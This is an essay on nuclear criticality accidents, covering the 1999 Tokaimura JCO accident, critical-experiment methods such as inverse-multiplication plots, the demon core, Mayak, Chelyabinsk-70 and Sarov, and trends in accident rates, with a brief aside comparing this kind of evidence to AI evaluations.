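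JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, mostly processed uranium enriched to 5% or less for commercial power reactors. The accident happened in a small separate building where JCO made more highly enriched uranium for special orders. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited two weeks later. According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), the building was used about two months a year. The September order was for about 16.8 kg of uranium, enriched to 18.8% and dissolved in nitric acid, for an experimental reactor called Joyo.

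### The licensed procedure and the one carried out

Richardson (2000), in *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-mura, Japan*, reports the findings of three American specialists who also went to the plant that October. At this enrichment, the licence limited workers to 2.4 kg of uranium at a time. They were supposed to dissolve each batch of uranium oxide powder in a dissolution tank, then pump the solution into narrow storage columns with a favourable geometry. Nitrogen gas would mix the solution in the columns, and workers would then draw the solution off into bottles.

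The building also had a precipitation vessel, in which ammonia turned dissolved uranium into solid particles. Orders for powder went through this vessel one batch at a time, but orders for solution did not need it.

The three workers began on 29 September. They dissolved each batch in a 10-litre steel bucket and moved the solution to a 5-litre flask. One of them then stood on steps and poured it into the precipitation vessel through a funnel that another held. They added four batches that day and two more the next morning. At about 10:35, near the end of the seventh batch, the vessel went critical. It held about 16.6 kg of uranium in 45 litres of solution.

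The precipitation vessel was 45 cm across, so 45 litres filled it to a depth of about 28 cm. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that a cylinder with these compact proportions needs only about 10% more uranium-235 than a sphere to become critical. In a column 15 cm across, for example, the same liquid would stand about 2.5 metres high, and far more neutrons would escape. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the 45 litres would have been far subcritical in the columns that the workers should have used. The vessel also had a jacket of cooling water around its lower half, which reflected neutrons back into the liquid.

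Richardson estimates that the solution went in at about a tenth of a litre per second and added about 10 cents of reactivity per second. At those rates, each litre added roughly a dollar of reactivity. If that held for the whole of the last batch, the vessel was about 6 dollars below critical after six batches, with a k of around 0.96. This calculation is crude, because the reactivity each litre adds changes as the vessel fills, but it gives some idea of how close the vessel was to criticality when the workers had still noticed nothing wrong.

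### Twenty hours of fission

The initial burst produced 2 or 3% of the accident's 2.5 × 10^18 fissions. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute calculated that nearly half of the total occurred in the first 25 minutes. The reaction then settled to a steadier level, which fell by about half over the next 17 hours.

The worker holding the funnel received the equivalent of 16 to 20 gray, after weighting for the greater biological effect of neutrons, and died 82 days later. The worker who was pouring received 6 to 10 gray and died after 210 days. The third, who was at a desk a few metres away, received between 1 and 4.5 gray and left hospital after almost three months.

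At first, nobody outside the building could be sure what had happened. Gamma-ray alarms sounded in three buildings and the staff evacuated. An ambulance crew arrived without dosimeters and apparently without knowing that the accident was nuclear. JCO took 44 minutes to tell the regulator, the Science and Technology Agency. Tonoike (2015), a retrospective by a Japanese criticality specialist, lists a release of radioactive material and a chemical accident involving fluoride among the early possibilities.

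The plant had no neutron detectors. According to the IAEA, staff from a neighbouring nuclear institute took the first neutron readings at the site boundary at about 17:05, six and a half hours after the burst, and only these readings showed that the reaction was still going. Near the site, neutrons delivered several times as much dose as gamma rays, so the earlier gamma readings had missed most of the dose.

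Computer modelling suggested that draining the cooling jacket would let enough neutrons escape to stop the reaction. The pipes ran outside the building, and from 2:35 the next morning teams of two approached them for two or three minutes at a time. Opening the drain valve released only a little water, so the workers broke the pipe and eventually blew argon through it. The reaction stopped at about 6:15. Others pumped in a boron solution, which strongly absorbs neutrons, to make sure the reaction could not restart. The plan had been to keep everyone below 100 millisieverts, but the highest dose among the workers who stopped the reaction was about 120, as measured by pocket dosimeters.

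Without waiting for advice from the national or prefectural government, the mayor of Tokaimura recommended at 15:00 on the first day that everyone within 350 metres leave, and 161 people did. The official investigation later judged this the right decision. At 22:30 the prefecture advised about 310,000 people within 10 km to stay indoors. It lifted the advice the following afternoon.

McLaughlin and colleagues call this the first process accident to give members of the public measurable doses. About 90% of the evacuated residents received less than 5 millisieverts, and none received more than 25. For comparison, people receive a few millisieverts a year from natural sources. Seven people working just outside the fence stayed for more than four hours, and provisional measurements put their doses at 6.4 to 15 millisieverts. Very little radioactive material escaped.

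### How the procedure drifted

JCO supplied the Joyo solution in uniform lots of about 40 litres, each containing 14.5 kg of uranium. The licence allowed only 2.4 kg at a time, so staff had to make about six batches uniform. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group critical of nuclear power, describes three methods. In the 1980s staff used "cross-blending", spreading portions of each batch among several small containers. In the 1990s they began mixing a whole lot in a storage column. This saved a good deal of time because a uniform lot needed only one laboratory analysis, which normally took several days. The third method was to mix the lot in the precipitation vessel.

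| Period | Batches mixed in | Main protection against criticality |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Small containers | Small amount in each container |
| 1995 and 1996 | Narrow storage column, about 16 kg in all | Shape of the column |
| September 1999 | Wide precipitation vessel, 16.6 kg in all | None |

The steel buckets were a separate change, and accounts differ on when JCO introduced them. Richardson gives 1986. *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, reproduces a chart from the official final report that dates the change to around 1993. The later date is probably more reliable, because the American visitors came when the investigation had barely started. The buckets saved about an hour of dissolving time per batch. They do not seem to have caused the accident, since solution from a bucket would have been safe in the columns.

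In the 1995 and 1996 campaigns, workers had mixed the uranium in the columns. Tsuchiya and colleagues list the reasons the workers gave afterwards. One was that as much as 16 kg had gone into the column in both campaigns, so they thought the same amount would cause no problem in the precipitation vessel.

The precipitation vessel seems never to have held several batches of this solution before. The IAEA reports that even JCO's revised manual of 1996 did not mention mixing batches there, and Richardson places the decision to do so shortly before the 1999 job. None of the investigations reports an earlier case. The vessel had presumably held single batches when JCO made powder, but a 2.4 kg batch of uranium at 18.8% enrichment contains only 0.45 kg of uranium-235, too little to go critical in a vessel of any shape.

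JCO's earlier success therefore came from a different configuration. It was fairly good evidence that 16 kg was safe in a narrow column, but even a hundred more campaigns with the column would have shown almost nothing about a tank 45 cm wide. The licensed process had protected workers through both the batch limit and the shape of the column. By 1995 staff were exceeding the batch limit nearly sevenfold, but the column's shape still prevented an accident. Unless they understood the physics, they could not tell from the absence of an accident which protection was responsible.

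Measuring neutrons during those campaigns would not have helped much either. Some accidents at other plants followed a gradual build-up of uranium or plutonium that a detector might have picked up, but at JCO, k in the columns was low in 1996 and rose dangerously over two days in 1999. The earlier warning was in a company flowsheet, which showed that six or seven batches, about 15 kg, could collect in the storage columns. Anyone who compared this with the licence would have seen that JCO had given up the batch limit.

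Tsuchiya and colleagues report that JCO's safety committee examined the actual practice in 1995 and approved it as free of criticality danger, but the American visitors were told in 1999 that nobody could find a record of such a review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2000), adds that the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the written procedure without involving the safety management division. These accounts may be compatible, since the committee could have approved the practice in 1995 and the safety division could have had no say in the written procedure a year later. JCO did not ask the regulator for approval, and company spokesmen told the media that they had expected it to refuse.

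### The licence's premise

JCO's application to handle the richer uranium included an analysis concluding that a criticality accident was not credible. The Science and Technology Agency reviewed the analysis and agreed, and the government granted permission in 1984. The NRC quotes the safety review as finding "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures".

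The conclusion that an accident was not credible was reasonable for the process on paper. One batch could not go critical anywhere in the building, and the columns gave further protection. The accident required seven times the batch limit in the wrong vessel. But Richardson's delegation thought the conclusion must have relied heavily on workers obeying the rules. If so, JCO and the regulator treated a conclusion about what would happen when people followed the procedure as a fact about the building.

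The official Japanese investigation criticised the licensing review for concentrating on equipment (Nuclear Safety Commission, *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee*, 1999, in translation). The review did not examine in detail how workers would redissolve powder and mix it into uniform lots, the step that went wrong.

The premise also affected emergency preparations. The plant's alarms measured gamma rays and were not designed for criticality accidents. The government left the plant out of its national plan for nuclear disasters. Nearby municipalities had stocked iodine tablets and practised for other emergencies, but they had no procedure for a criticality accident. Kanamori (2001), a member of the emergency team, notes in *JCO criticality accident termination operation* that there was no equipment for stopping one either.

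Training suffered as well. JCO officials told the American visitors that workers learned the mass limits but not the consequences of criticality. The workers had also seen colleagues exceed the limits without harm.

Regulators inspected JCO seven times after licensing it, the last time in 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear plant nearby in 1997, they considered inspecting JCO again. According to the NRC, they decided against it because JCO had had no reportable events. By then, JCO had already mixed 16 kg lots in two campaigns and written a new manual without permission, changes that regulators could have discovered only by inspecting. Monthly patrols began in 1998, and officials visited the building twice, but it was idle both times.

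The wider nuclear industry was confident too. Tsuchiya and colleagues report that less than a month before the accident, a senior figure in Japan's Atomic Industry Forum told a conference that the country's nuclear industry had "an operating performance of 40 years without any accident". Even without the 1997 explosion, a record built mainly on power stations would have been poor evidence about a small building where people poured uranium by hand. The Japan Times (1999) reported that the investigators wanted the country to drop the myth that nuclear operations were "absolutely safe".

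### Why the workers used the wrong vessel

The same newspaper report attributes the accident to unsafe operations by the workers. They did break the rules, and the official investigation lists their overfilling of the vessel as the direct cause. But it also lists six other problems, in the procedure, operational management, technical management, business management, licensing and regulation.

There is also good evidence that the workers did not knowingly take a deadly risk. Before starting, they asked an expert in the company's management whether it was safe to mix the solution in the precipitation vessel. Tsuchiya and colleagues report that the expert said yes, apparently thinking they meant low-enriched uranium. That answer would probably have been right for uranium enriched to 5%, because 16.6 kg would have contained about 0.83 kg of uranium-235. This is barely the minimum that can go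 critical under ideal conditions even when the uranium is highly enriched, and low-enriched uranium needs more. The workers' uranium was enriched to 18.8%, so it contained 3.1 kg of uranium-235.

Two of the three workers had never run this process, and the third had only a few months' experience of it. The NRC thinks they would very likely have avoided the shortcut if they had understood how this uranium differed from the kind they usually handled. That seems plausible, particularly since they had asked.

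The workers had a strong practical reason to avoid the columns. The drain cock was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made filling bottles awkward. The precipitation vessel was easier to empty and had a stirrer. The workers complained that the column was inconvenient for mixing and said that poor working conditions made them want to finish quickly. They also wanted to finish the dissolving early so that new crew members arriving in October could learn the job from its first stage. The investigation partly agreed with the complaint, finding that the method of dissolving and mixing 40-litre lots was unsuitable and that JCO should have considered whether safe equipment was also practical to use.

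JCO was under financial pressure too. Its sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. The NRC says the company had laid off about a third of its workforce in the year before the accident and was under pressure to deliver the Joyo order on time. This helps explain the inexperienced crew and the interest in saving time, but its link to the choice of vessel is less direct. The Nuclear Safety Commission found it difficult to see how the efficiency measures had led to the accident. It still presumed, offering little evidence, that the pursuit of efficiency had weakened employees' sense of responsibility.

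Tsuchiya and colleagues put more weight on *kaizen*, the practice of having staff continually improve production. Workers at JCO often changed a procedure before managers revised the manual, which fits the history of the buckets and the columns well. But Tsuchiya and colleagues also say that many Japanese companies practised *kaizen*, so it cannot explain much unless we add JCO's other weakness, that nobody competent in criticality checked each change.

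These explanations are mostly compatible. The awkward columns and the wish to save time explain why the workers wanted to use another vessel, and their poor training explains why they did not see the danger. Management and the regulator failed to provide checks that might have caught the mistake. Blaming the workers alone is the least convincing explanation, because they had asked about the step that killed two of them and were given the wrong answer.

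Officials at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute asked the American visitors how far a plant must prepare for workers who follow no rules, and how it can tell that its safety culture is getting worse. The visitors recommended better training and closer observation of the work. JCO's accident record would not have shown that its safety culture was getting worse, because the record stayed clean throughout the decline.

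### Legal consequences and later reviews

The government revoked JCO's licence, and prosecutors charged six company officials with professional negligence. Iino writes in a teaching case for engineers that the plant manager was among those tried and that JCO closed its operations. According to news reports, JCO expected to pay nearby residents and businesses at least $93 million in compensation. Japan also amended its law on nuclear materials and passed a new one on preparing for nuclear emergencies.

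The US NRC reviewed the seven causes the investigation identified and decided that none required a change to its own oversight. It was judging its own work, but US oversight did differ from Japan's, since American rules already required criticality alarms and inspectors regularly checked procedures at the plants.

In a 2015 review of the experts' response to the emergency, Tonoike found that they judged the chain reaction itself adequately, but that the decisions about protecting the public had too little technical basis.

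## Critical experiments: what measurement below the threshold revealed

The JCO plant had no neutron detectors, so nobody could watch the tank approach criticality as the workers filled it. In critical experiments, people deliberately bring fissile material close to k = 1 to find out how much of it a given arrangement can hold, and by counting neutrons they can usually tell how close they have come. Accidents still happened in the laboratories that ran these experiments, and some killed people who understood criticality very well.

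### Neutron multiplication

A subcritical system cannot keep a chain reaction going, but it does amplify neutrons that come from elsewhere. Suppose a small neutron source sits inside some fissile material. For every neutron from the source, the next generation contains k neutrons on average, the generation after that contains k², and so on. The total is the neutron multiplication, M:

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

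Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term:

kM = k + k² + k³ + …

Subtracting this from the line above leaves M − kM = 1, so

M = 1/(1 − k)

The formula works only below criticality, because at k = 1 or more the terms of the series do not shrink and the sum grows without limit.

M doubles each time the gap between k and 1 halves. It is 2 at k = 0.5 and 20 at k = 0.95, so a neutron counter would register ten times as many neutrons at the higher k. In the earlier example of a slowly growing deposit, M would have risen from 10 to 100 during the nine months without an accident.

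M is awkward to extrapolate because it grows without limit. Its reciprocal, 1/M = 1 − k, is easier to extrapolate because it falls to zero at criticality. Experimenters count the neutrons from the source alone, count again after each addition of material, and plot the first count divided by the new one. The counter catches only a small fraction of the neutrons, but this fraction cancels out of the ratio as long as it stays the same.

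Suppose the counter registers 100 neutrons a second from the source alone, and an experimenter then stacks uranium blocks around it. The numbers here are invented:

| Blocks | Counts per second | 1/M | Critical number predicted from the last two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 161 | 0.62 | |
| 30 | 222 | 0.45 | 56 |
| 40 | 417 | 0.24 | 51 |
| 45 | 833 | 0.12 | 50 |

Between 20 and 30 blocks, 1/M falls by 0.17. At that rate, it would fall the remaining 0.45 to zero after about 26 more blocks, so the first prediction is 56. But the line bends downward, and extrapolating from later points gives 51 and then 50. Someone who trusted the first prediction and went straight to 54 blocks would cause an accident. Some curves bend the other way, which makes the early predictions too low and therefore safe. A careful experimenter therefore adds only part of the predicted remainder, counts again and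 redraws the line.

*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996), a Los Alamos conference paper, recommends this stepwise approach for any system that is not already well understood. A second person should check each plotted point before the next step, in case the first has misread the data. The experimenter also has to wait for the neutron count to level off. This takes longer close to criticality because each chain runs through more generations, so an early reading makes the system look further from critical than it is.

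Impatience of this kind caused an accident at Hanford in November 1951. Experimenters were filling a sphere with plutonium solution to find its critical mass. With the sphere 93% full, they withdrew a cadmium safety rod by remote control, in steps, without waiting long enough between them. The resulting burst, which injured no one, produced 8 × 10^16 fissions, according to McLaughlin and colleagues.

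The first large use of the stepwise approach was Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. It went critical on 2 December 1942, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Louis Alexander Slotin*. The physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues stacked graphite and uranium in layers under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. They took neutron counts as the pile grew and used them to predict the layer at which it could become critical. That day, they withdrew the last control rod a little at a time and checked each count against Fermi's calculations.

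Nobody had crossed this threshold before, but the team could work out where it was from measurements made entirely below it, because they knew from theory that 1/M reaches zero exactly at criticality. Nobody knows of a quantity with this property for AI evaluations.

### An undrawn graph and parts that moved

On 18 April 1952, experimenters at Los Alamos were using a machine called Jemima, which brought two stacks of enriched uranium plates together by remote control. They had already assembled nine plates, then ten. McLaughlin and colleagues say that a plot of 1/M against the number of plates clearly shows that eleven would be too many. The operating rules required such a plot, but nobody had drawn one. Two people had independently calculated the next step, and both had made an error.

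The eleventh plate caused a burst of 1.5 × 10^16 fissions before the automatic safety system separated the stacks. Nobody received any radiation, and the uranium was undamaged.

The check they skipped, a graph of 1/M, needed almost no mathematics. If 1/M falls in a straight line and the count more than doubles when one plate is added, another plate like it will make the system critical. The second person's calculation was a weaker safeguard because it could contain the same mistakes as the first, whereas a graph would have compared the plan with the uranium's measured behavior.

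In a similar series of experiments at Oak Ridge in November 1961, experimenters added uranium or paraffin, a little at a time, to an assembly in two parts. Every version before the last stayed subcritical when the parts were fully together. The last one, with about 75 kg of uranium, became critical while the parts were still 7 cm apart.

*Criticality Accidents* describes another case, in which experimenters replaced a whole section of an assembly at once and took no measurements as they inserted the core. They had inferred from an earlier mock-up that the overall change would be minor, but it came to about 10 dollars of reactivity.

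The accident at Livermore, California, on 26 March 1963 is harder to blame on the experimenters. They were studying 47 kg of enriched uranium formed into concentric cylinders, with a beryllium reflector. Inside a heavily shielded vault, a lift raised the central cylinder into the outer rings in steps. The team made seven multiplication measurements without trouble. The eighth assembly also looked normal until the system suddenly became highly supercritical. They heard an explosive sound and a few seconds later saw uranium melting and burning.

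The central cylinder had probably been slightly off centre, so it lifted one or more of the rings as it rose. After the eighth assembly, the rings dropped into their proper places around the core and k rose abruptly. The measurements may have been accurate for the arrangement in the vault at the time, but the experimenters thought they had a different arrangement. About 15 kg of uranium burned and another 10 kg melted. No one received more than 1.2 millisieverts.

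Even shutting an experiment down can change the arrangement. In February 1951, a Los Alamos team measured how close two large pieces of enriched uranium could come under water. They reached a multiplication of 65.5, which by the ideal formula means a k of about 0.985, and then triggered the shutdown. A fast pneumatic cylinder began lifting one piece out of the water, and the rush of water swung the pieces closer together, past prompt critical. The team had measured the distance to criticality correctly, but not what would happen during the shutdown. Nobody received a dose because they were working by remote control.

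### Mayak, 1958: the solution left in the tank

After the fatal accident of 1957, the Mayak plant set up its own critical experiments. Many of its vessels lacked a favourable geometry, and staff could only calculate how much uranium solution each could safely hold. The new experiments used a vessel 75 cm across, typical of those in the plant, with a neutron source inside and a counter underneath. The team plotted inverse multiplication as they added solution, and worked behind a tank of water half a metre thick.

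On 2 January 1958, the experimenters finished an experiment and began to drain the solution into narrow 6-litre bottles. The procedure required them to continue until the vessel was empty. After filling some bottles, they judged that the remaining solution was highly subcritical and decided to pour it out to save time. They removed the source and its tube, unbolted the vessel from its stand, and three of them lifted it.

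There was a flash, and solution hit the ceiling about 5 metres up. The three people holding the vessel each received about 60 gray and died within six days. A fourth person, standing 2.5 metres away, survived but later lost her sight.

McLaughlin and colleagues put the volume at 58.4 litres, which would have been only about 13 cm deep in a vessel that wide. Tilting a wide, shallow layer makes the liquid deeper on one side, so fewer neutrons escape. The experimenters' bodies also reflected neutrons back into the solution, and carrying the vessel closer to the floor may have added to this. Together, these changes took the system past prompt critical. Few stray neutrons were present to start a chain reaction, so k could rise further before the burst began, which made the burst more violent.

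Their judgment may have been wrong even before they touched the vessel. The tank that went critical at Oak Ridge in 1956 held almost the same volume, 58.9 litres, at almost the same depth and width. Its solution contained about a quarter more uranium-235 per litre, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that the Mayak solution was not very far below criticality on its stand. A final count with the source in place would have helped to establish how close it was, but not what k would be with three people holding a tilted tank.

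The team was dedicated and knowledgeable, and the experiment had gone safely. They died afterwards, during work they regarded as clearing up. Mayak dismantled the apparatus and ended the programme.

### The demon core

The two best-known criticality accidents happened at Los Alamos, nine months apart, with the same plutonium bomb core, later called the "demon core". It was made of two nickel-coated hemispheres weighing 6.2 kg in total. In both accidents, an experimenter was surrounding the core by hand with material that reflects neutrons.

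On the evening of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was stacking 4.4 kg tungsten carbide bricks around the core. As he moved the last brick over the stack, he saw from the neutron counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He began to pull it away, but it slipped from his hand and fell onto the centre. He pushed the brick off and took the stack apart.

The burst released about 10^16 fissions and gave Daghlian about 5.1 sieverts (a sievert is a gray weighted for biological damage). He died on 15 September, 25 days later. McLaughlin and colleagues give 28 days, which does not match the recorded dates. A guard in the building received a much smaller dose.

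Daghlian knew from the counters how close the assembly was to criticality, and he tried to move the brick away. But he was already holding it directly above the core, and it fell onto the assembly. Six weeks later, Los Alamos repeated the experiment to estimate his dose and reached about 60 cents above delayed critical without going prompt critical.

According to Malenfant, the laboratory also barred people from doing hazardous experiments alone. Zeilig (2016), in *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"*, adds that staff developed two small spacers to stop the halves of a beryllium reflector from closing completely around a core.

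Louis Slotin, a Canadian physicist, had been Daghlian's friend and had spent many hours with him at the hospital. He was one of the most experienced people in the world at handling plutonium, and had helped assemble the first atomic bomb. By May 1946, he was preparing to leave Los Alamos, and Alvin Graves was due to take over some of the work.

Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room, wrote an account of the accident a week later, which Malenfant reproduces. On the afternoon of 21 May, Graves asked Slotin to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin first said he did not have the right materials, then remembered that some plutonium cores were there for Schreiber's tests. He offered to do one "in about two minutes" with a beryllium reflector. Schreiber replied that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. He was joking, because everyone there trusted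 Slotin's judgment.

Slotin set the core in the lower half of the reflector and lowered the upper half over it, with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of the upper half rested on the lower half, and he held the opposite edge up with the tip of a screwdriver. Turning the screwdriver changed the width of the gap, and closing the gap completely would make the assembly supercritical. A neutron source was in place, and the counters were running.

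Two or three minutes after Slotin started, the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. People saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the shell off, probably in less than half a second, but by then the core had produced 3 × 10^15 fissions. He had received about 21 sieverts and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 0.37 and 3.6 sieverts.

Accounts conflict over what happened to the spacers. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had put wedges in place to catch the shell if it slipped, and that they failed. Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, says that Slotin removed a spacer just before the slip. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* gives a version based on the security guard's memories, in which Slotin was removing a spacer with the screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped and the other spacers fell out. Neither witness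 is ideal, since Schreiber was concentrating on other work and the guard, as quoted by Wellerstein, said he did not know what the sphere was. Whatever happened to the spacers, nothing stopped the shell from closing when the screwdriver moved.

Schreiber concluded that no safety device he had seen at Los Alamos, if triggered by a neutron monitor, could have acted quickly enough to save Slotin.

### What Slotin's earlier successes were worth

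Slotin had done the demonstration "several times before", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Death of Louis Slotin*. A common figure is nearly a dozen, but nobody seems to have kept a log. Malenfant complains that even the final attempt had no detailed plan or record.

His colleagues drew conclusions from his experience. Schreiber wrote that he had paid little attention because he assumed Slotin had done this before and knew how far he could safely go. Earlier successes were some evidence that Slotin could control the gap and knew how the core would respond, but weak evidence about the chance of a slip. Someone who slips on average once in 12 attempts has about a one-in-three chance of completing 12 without slipping. Slotin's earlier successes also did not make a slip any less dangerous.

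Fermi reportedly warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on (*The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin*, The New Yorker, 2016). Zeilig places this after Daghlian's death, which would mean Slotin died within about nine months of the warning. People may have remembered it partly because it came true, but the reasoning would have been sound at the time, because Fermi could see without accident statistics that only a hand holding a screwdriver kept the shell open.

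The people in the room raised no objection. Schreiber wrote in his 1946 report that most of them knew enough about critical assemblies to protest and should share the responsibility equally. But nearly fifty years later, he wrote in a letter to Zeilig that several colleagues had known about the demonstrations but had not been aware of the unsafe method until it was too late. The report is probably the better guide to what they thought then, though it covers only that afternoon and does not record who had watched the earlier demonstrations.

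In a letter of June 1946, another colleague, Philip Morrison, described the accident as the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment". The word "usual" suggests that other experiments had been careless too. Morrison also wrote warmly of Slotin in the letter, which the Los Alamos Historical Society has published, so the description does not look like an attempt to blame him.

Schreiber's later letter also identifies a design flaw that anyone could have found without an accident. Slotin lowered the upper shell, so a slip would close the assembly. He should have fixed the upper shell in place and raised the lower one towards it, so that if anything slipped, the parts would fall away from each other. Daghlian's experiment had the same flaw, since the brick was above the core when it fell.

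### Working at a distance

Los Alamos stopped all hand assembly after Slotin's death. A memo soon afterwards, quoted in The New Yorker, called for remote controls and "more liberal use of the inverse-square law". By 1947 the laboratory had a new building for critical experiments, with the operators about a quarter of a mile (400 metres) away. Because radiation spreads out as it travels, the dose at 400 metres is about 160,000 times smaller than at 1 metre, even before air absorbs any of it.

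Schreiber supported remote control but worried that nobody would be there to end a burst, as Slotin had by throwing off the shell. Without a fast automatic shutdown, he feared, there might be a real explosion that could hurt people behind a shield. Later experience was more reassuring. The worst accident with Godiva, the bare uranium sphere at Los Alamos, released forty times as many fissions as Slotin's before the uranium's own expansion ended the burst. It warped the metal and came close to melting part of it, but only about 1.4% of the energy went into mechanical force.

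| Accident | Where people were | Fissions | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daghlian, 1945 | At the assembly | 1 × 10^16 | 5.1 sieverts (fatal) |
| Slotin, 1946 | At the assembly | 3 × 10^15 | 21 sieverts (fatal) |
| Jemima, 1952 | Remote controls | 1.5 × 10^16 | None |
| Godiva, 1957 | 400 metres away | 1.2 × 10^17 | Insignificant |
| Livermore, 1963 | Outside a shielded vault | 3.8 × 10^17 | 0.0012 sieverts |

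The Livermore accident released more than a hundred times as many fissions as Slotin's, but the highest dose was less than one ten-thousandth as large. In *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility*, Geer, Koontz and colleagues judged that distance, with shielding in some cases, would protect staff even from an accident of 10^19 fissions.

Los Alamos therefore made accidents with its critical assemblies survivable, even those caused by mistakes nobody had foreseen, but it did not stop them from happening. The rest of the laboratory lacked this protection, and the December 1958 accident in the plutonium plant killed an operator.

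### Chelyabinsk-70 and Sarov

Remote control protects people while a machine brings the last parts together, but someone usually has to build those parts by hand first. Two later accidents killed experienced specialists during this hand assembly, the first at a Soviet weapons laboratory and the second at a Russian one. Both laboratories had remote-controlled machines.

On Friday 5 April 1968, a team at Chelyabinsk-70, in the Urals, assembled a hollow sphere of enriched uranium inside a thick reflector of natural uranium. Two specialists stayed into the evening to repeat the experiment with one change. They filled the hollow with a ball of polyethylene, a hydrogen-rich plastic that slows neutrons much as water does. The senior specialist expected it to make little difference.

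The lower half of the reflector should have been about 100 mm below its closed position while they worked, but they had left it only 30 mm below after the daytime experiment. The investigation identified this as the primary cause. The senior specialist then lowered the 308 kg upper half with a hoist while the junior specialist guided it with both hands. The machine had no remote control for this step.

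Just before the upper half touched the core, the assembly went past prompt critical. An automatic system dropped the lower half of the reflector and ended the burst, but both specialists had received fatal doses. One died after three days and the other after 54. Before leaving, the senior specialist wrote in the log that the polyethylene had a larger effect than expected.

They had switched off the instrument that should have alerted them to rising multiplication. It could have helped, but perhaps not at the speed they were working. Near the end, the falling reflector was adding about 40 dollars of reactivity per second, enough to take the assembly from 5 dollars below critical to critical in an eighth of a second. To use the measurements, they would have had to stop the hoist several times on the way down.

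The laboratory's rule was that "every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical." The team had, in a sense, measured the daytime assembly, because they had built it and it had behaved as they expected. Putting the plastic ball inside made it a new system, so the rule applied again. The investigators blamed overconfidence and haste, and noted that both specialists had theatre tickets for that evening.

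The accident at Sarov, another weapons laboratory, on 17 June 1997 began with a copying error. An experimenter wanted to recreate an assembly of enriched uranium and copper that had worked safely in 1972. The outside diameter of the copper reflector was 205 mm in the original logbook, but the experimenter wrote down 265 mm. The largest copper shells available had an outside diameter of 258 mm and an inside diameter of 167 mm, so the copper in the lower half was about 45 mm thick instead of 19 mm.

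The experimenter, working alone and without the required paperwork, built the lower half by hand. As he was placing the first copper shell on top, it dropped and the assembly went past prompt critical. He saw the flash, left the room and reported the accident. He had received more than 45 gray and died less than three days later.

The machine's automatic shutdown lowered the table, but this did not help because the whole critical assembly was sitting on it. The designers had expected the danger to come when the machine brought two halves together. After the first burst, the assembly settled into a steady reaction that lasted six and a half days, until staff took it apart by remote control.

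The 1972 experiment was good evidence about a reflector 19 mm thick but, like JCO's earlier campaigns with the narrow column, it had no bearing on the assembly the experimenter built. In this case, he did not know that his assembly was different. Counting neutrons after each layer could have revealed the difference, since thicker copper would have raised the multiplication above what he expected, but counting could not have stopped the last shell from falling.

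Malenfant had anticipated this kind of accident thirteen months earlier and recommended guidelines for the hand work needed to build remotely operated experiments. Sarov had also had a warning in 1963, when two people adjusted a machine with a plutonium assembly still in place and accidentally closed it. Both developed radiation sickness but survived. The detectors that should have triggered the shutdown were not operating.

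McLaughlin and colleagues list 15 accidents with metal assemblies of this general kind. In ten of them, the operators were at a distance or behind shielding, and none received a significant dose. In the other five, someone was working at the assembly, and five people died in total. Distance explains the contrast well, though this is not a controlled comparison, because several of the remote accidents released more fissions than the ones that killed Daghlian, Slotin and the two specialists at Chelyabinsk-70. The Sarov accident of 1997 released even more fissions, but almost all of them occurred after the experimenter had left the room.

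These experimenters could count neutrons to estimate how far a particular assembly was from criticality, often well enough to predict the effect of the next step. The estimate was no longer reliable once they added a plastic ball, lifted a tank or used thicker copper, so they had to measure again. Counting also did not protect them when a falling brick or shell could make the assembly critical faster than anyone could react.

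## Accident counts, near misses and why the rate fell

In a critical experiment, neutron counts show roughly how far an assembly is from criticality. Process plants rarely had such a measurement, so people judged their safety partly by how many criticality accidents they had had. American process plants had none until June 1958, after about 13 years of work with significant quantities of fissile material. They then had six in just over six years, and one more in 1978.

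This table counts the 22 process accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues describe, with Soviet plants listed under Russia:

| Period | Russia | United States | Britain and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950–1954 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1955–1959 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1960–1964 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1965–1969 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1970–1979 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1980–1989 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990–1999 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

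According to McLaughlin and colleagues, Russia and the United States each had about one accident a year at the peak and about one every ten years after the mid-1960s. The later figure fits Russia, which had three accidents in the 34 years from 1966 to 1999, but American plants had only one in that period. Across all four countries, the rate fell from about 1.7 accidents a year (15 in the nine years from 1957 to 1965) to about one every six years (six in the following 34 years).

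No process accident after 1999 appears to have become public. At the 1966–1999 rate, we would expect about five accidents in the 27 years since Tokaimura, and the chance of none would be below 1%. The risk has probably fallen again, or plants are doing less of the work that used to cause accidents. We can't tell which from the count alone.

### What a forecast made in 1958 would have missed

At the start of 1958, American plants had gone 13 years without an accident. By the end of 1964, they had had six. A forecast that took the earlier record literally would have predicted none. A more cautious forecaster might have assumed that the plants had been lucky and that the true rate was one accident in 13 years, which would give about half an accident over those seven years. If the rate had been constant at one in 13 years, the chance of six or more would have been well below one in 10,000, so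 something had changed.

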